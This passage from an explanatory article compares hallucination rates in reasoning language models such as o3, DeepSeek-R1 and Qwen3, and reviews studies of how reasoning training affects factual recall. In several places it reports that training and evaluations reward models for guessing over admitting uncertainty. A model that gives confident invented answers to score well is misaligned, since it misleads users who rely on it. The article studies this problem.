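The third possibility is unlikely. It would mean that o1 correctly answered only 14% of all the questions and o4-mini 27%, which doesn't fit OpenAI's remark that o4-mini did worse because it knows less. Under the other two, o3 attempted far more questions than o1 and was also wrong in a larger share of its attempts. All three assume that an answer is either right or wrong, so the estimates would change if a correct answer could also contain a hallucinated detail.

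If o3 had attempted 92% of the questions but made mistakes as often per attempt as o1, it would have hallucinated on about 23% of all questions. More attempts would then explain about 7 of the 17 points by which the hallucination rate rose. The other 10 points come from o3 being wrong more often when it attempted an answer.

Those 10 points don't necessarily mean that o3's memory is less accurate. Presumably o1 declined many of the questions it found hardest. Suppose the two models did equally well on the questions that o1 attempted. The additional questions that o3 attempted would then make up 29% of the test, with 12% of the test answered correctly and 17% incorrectly. A model with the same knowledge as o1 that guessed more often could produce the same totals. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to compare the models on the questions that both attempted.

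On these figures, o3 is better than o1 only if a wrong answer does less than about 70% as much harm as a right answer does good.

Tests that count only correct answers don't penalize wrong ones. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, discusses a September 2025 article in which OpenAI argued that standard training and evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. o3's results fit this argument. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer and began answering questions it had previously declined.

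The PersonQA results can't show what reasoning contributes, because OpenAI trained all three models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. The card has no figures for o3 with less reasoning or for a model without a reasoning trace. It also doesn't mention search in these tests, and 49% on SimpleQA would be very low for a model that could look up the answers. The results therefore concern recall without documents. A model that guesses about an architect when it has no page might also guess when the page doesn't mention the architect, but PersonQA doesn't test this.

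### Complete and incomplete training

The card led researchers to ask whether training models to reason makes them less factual. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they came from, or with the closest ones available. In full training, a model first learns to imitate long reasoning traces, then goes through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some developers use only one of these stages.

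The models answered the questions in SimpleQA and TriviaQA without documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the pairs, with the reasoning model second:

| Training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
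| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Traces only | Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Traces only | Qwen3-14B-Base, Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained both on traces and with reinforcement learning improved on both sets. The three trained only with reinforcement learning got worse, except that one gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA. The five trained only on traces lost between 0.4 and 9.6 points on average. Yao and colleagues conclude that full training generally reduces hallucination and incomplete training increases it.

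However, they measured accuracy, which counts a declined question as a wrong answer. By that measure, o3 improved on o1 in both of OpenAI's tests, including the one in which its hallucination rate doubled. Yao and colleagues begin with the puzzle that DeepSeek reported better SimpleQA results for R1 while OpenAI reported more hallucination for o3. Much of this apparent conflict comes from comparing accuracy with hallucination rate.

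Some of the wrong outputs contained no answer. One of the two faults that Yao and colleagues looked for in the wrong outputs of three reasoning models was flaw repetition, in which the model repeats the same faulty thought, sometimes until it runs out of space. In one case, a model repeated a false line of dialogue from a television series and never reached an answer. Flaw repetition appeared in 17.8% of the wrong SimpleQA outputs of DeepMath-Zero, which was trained only with reinforcement learning, and in 5.6% of those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, which went through both training stages. A reader would see that such an output had failed and wouldn't come away with a false belief.

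The second fault is a mismatch between the trace and the answer. When asked who founded the jazz group Red Hot Peppers, one model settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace but named Fred Hager in its answer. Such mismatches occurred in at most 4.6% of wrong outputs.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. They asked each question ten times and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is a perfect match, fell from 0.146 to 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero and by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B. A larger gap makes confidence a less reliable basis for deciding when a model should decline to answer.

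The researchers also tested whether a small classifier could predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be right. Nine of the ten accuracies they give for this test are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores. They may have copied the wrong figures, so it is best not to rely on this test.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they compared models released by other groups, with different data and training settings. A later survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), cites the comparison as consistently finding more hallucination in reasoning models, although the four with full training improved. Another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is closer to the results. It describes growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more but treats the effect of full training as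 unsettled.

### Rewards for the final answer

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, blame reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. They compared six pairs of models on three tests. TruthfulQA measures whether models repeat common human falsehoods, HalluQA is a similar test in Chinese, and HaluEval asks the model to pick the correct one of two answers. The reasoning models did worse in these pairs, which included DeepSeek-V3 and R1. OpenAI's models were not among the six pairs, but they appear in a later table of scores (higher is better):

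| Models | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| GPT-4o, o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

OpenAI's reasoning model did better on all three tests, so the results don't support a general rule. The results for R1 also conflict with those of Yao and colleagues, who found R1 more accurate than V3. Differences between the tests may explain this, since a model can be better at recalling obscure facts and still repeat popular misconceptions more often.

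Some of the HaluEval scores are hard to interpret. A small model trained on R1's traces scored 11.6%, whereas random guessing between two answers would score about 50%. Many of its outputs probably contained no usable choice, which is a different failure from accepting a false claim.

Li and Ng support their explanation with a mathematical argument. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A single attempt then changes the weights only if the answer is right. The variance of this training signal is proportional to

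p(1 − p)

Li and Ng describe the variance as extremely high when p is small. The absolute variance falls, from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.01, but the variance relative to the square of the average signal, (1 − p)/p, rises from 1 to 99. On hard questions, the model therefore learns from rare and erratic successes.

They infer from this that the model has to keep trying varied answers to find the rare right ones, which may leave it more prone to making things up. They also infer that a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so nothing pushes it to change. The varied answers could explain new errors if the variety persists after training, but the missing reward explains only why old errors survive.

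Their remedy adds a reward for factual reasoning. During training, Vectara's HHEM compares each sentence of the trace with the evidence that accompanies the question. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The total reward is the average sentence score, plus 1 if the answer is correct.

Reinforcement learning normally makes every word of a successful attempt more likely and every word of a failed one less likely. Li and Ng's method also reverses this for contradicted sentences in a successful attempt and supported sentences in a failed one.

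They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems. The model's score rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Training on the same data with a reward only for correct answers produced lower scores on HaluEval and MATH-500.

The reward would do little to stop a model from naming Ines Falk as the architect in an answer about the Velmark Bridge. The page neither supports nor contradicts that claim, so the sentence scores 0, the same as "Wait". The method discourages recalled facts that conflict with the evidence, but the only penalty for one that fills a gap is a missed chance to raise the average score.

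### Answers gained and lost through reasoning

These studies mostly compare models with different weights. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, ran Qwen3 models on TriviaQA with reasoning on and off and checked what happened to each question. The table shows three of the five sizes:

| Qwen3 size | Correct, reasoning off | Corrected by reasoning | Made wrong by reasoning | Correct, reasoning on |
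|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.7% | 12.3% | 5.4% | 31.6% |
| 8B | 52.2% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 56.4% |
| 32B | 61.2% | 10.2% | 6.3% | 65.1% |

Overall, reasoning helped models of every size, in line with the experiments on recall in Gemini and Qwen, but it also changed many answers from right to wrong. With reasoning on, the 8B model got wrong about one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly with reasoning off. In one example, a model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues found phrases such as "Hmm, not sure" in many of these reasoning traces.

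Some of the changes are due to chance rather than reasoning. The models' word choices were partly random, so running the same mode twice would also turn some right answers into wrong ones. A repeat run with reasoning off would show how many.

Wang and colleagues then trained the models to avoid such losses. Ordinary reinforcement learning would compare a group of attempts, all made with reasoning on, and favour those that score above the group's average. Wang and colleagues used groups of eight in which six attempts used reasoning and two did not. A correct answer scored 1 and anything else scored −1, with a small bonus for correct formatting.

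Suppose the model is always right on a question with reasoning off but only half the time with it on. The average score is 0 for the attempts with reasoning and 0.25 for the mixed group, so a correct answer with reasoning is only 0.75 above the mixed group's average, and a wrong one is 1.25 below it. Compared with a group in which every attempt uses reasoning, mixing the two kinds of attempt weakens the encouragement for good traces and increases the penalty for bad ones. If the model is always wrong without reasoning, the effect is reversed.

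Qwen3-8B averaged 25.7% across six sets of factual questions with reasoning off and 27.6% with it on. Its average was 27.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 29.6% after training on mixed groups. The choice of training questions mattered as much as the method. Wang and colleagues selected questions on which the reasoning and non-reasoning modes differed clearly. When they trained Qwen3-4B on random questions instead, its average barely changed.

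The method reduces reasoning errors, but its reward is −1 for both a declined question and a wrong answer, so it wouldn't discourage the kind of guessing that may explain o3's results.

### Did the rise continue?

OpenAI has since reported lower factual error rates. The GPT-5 system card claims significant advances in reducing hallucinations, and *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* claims that the two models benefit from the same advances in factuality as the larger GPT-6 Astra. According to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, the GPT-6.2 version that reached ChatGPT in November 2026 hallucinates considerably less. The rise from o1 to o3 therefore doesn't look like the start of a steady trend, but these are OpenAI's own claims, and they don't include a PersonQA rate to compare with o3's 33%.

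The improvement has been uneven. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of that model's system card, Zvi notes a rise in overconfident answers in a test that imitates ordinary use. OpenAI suspected that false alarms in the measurement caused the rise.

Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, on 29 October to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. As with the later versions of DeepSeek-V3, an update can raise the error rate even when it isn't meant to make the model reason more.

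OpenAI's published rates may also be weak evidence about long reasoning. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it runs all safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it offers, because these account for the vast majority of use. If that includes its factuality tests, the results reflect what most users can expect, but not what happens at higher settings.

*HalluWorld*, a paper by outside researchers, compared models' error rates at different reasoning settings. GPT-5.5's overall error rate was 4.8% with reasoning off, 5.0% at low and medium effort, and 4.8% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 7.2% with reasoning off and 7.7% to 8.1% with it on. The questions were about an artificial world described to the model, so they didn't test memory of real people.

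*PhantomBench* (2026) is closer to PersonQA because it asks about terms and entities that don't exist, so any substantive answer must be invented. Reasoning models had higher hallucination rates than non-reasoning ones. They were more likely to abstain when asked whether something existed, but failed much more often when the question presupposed that it existed and asked for a meaning, date or place.

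More reasoning did not raise the rate further, and gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. However, its traces at medium and high effort often exceeded the token limit, which may have kept some invented answers from appearing.
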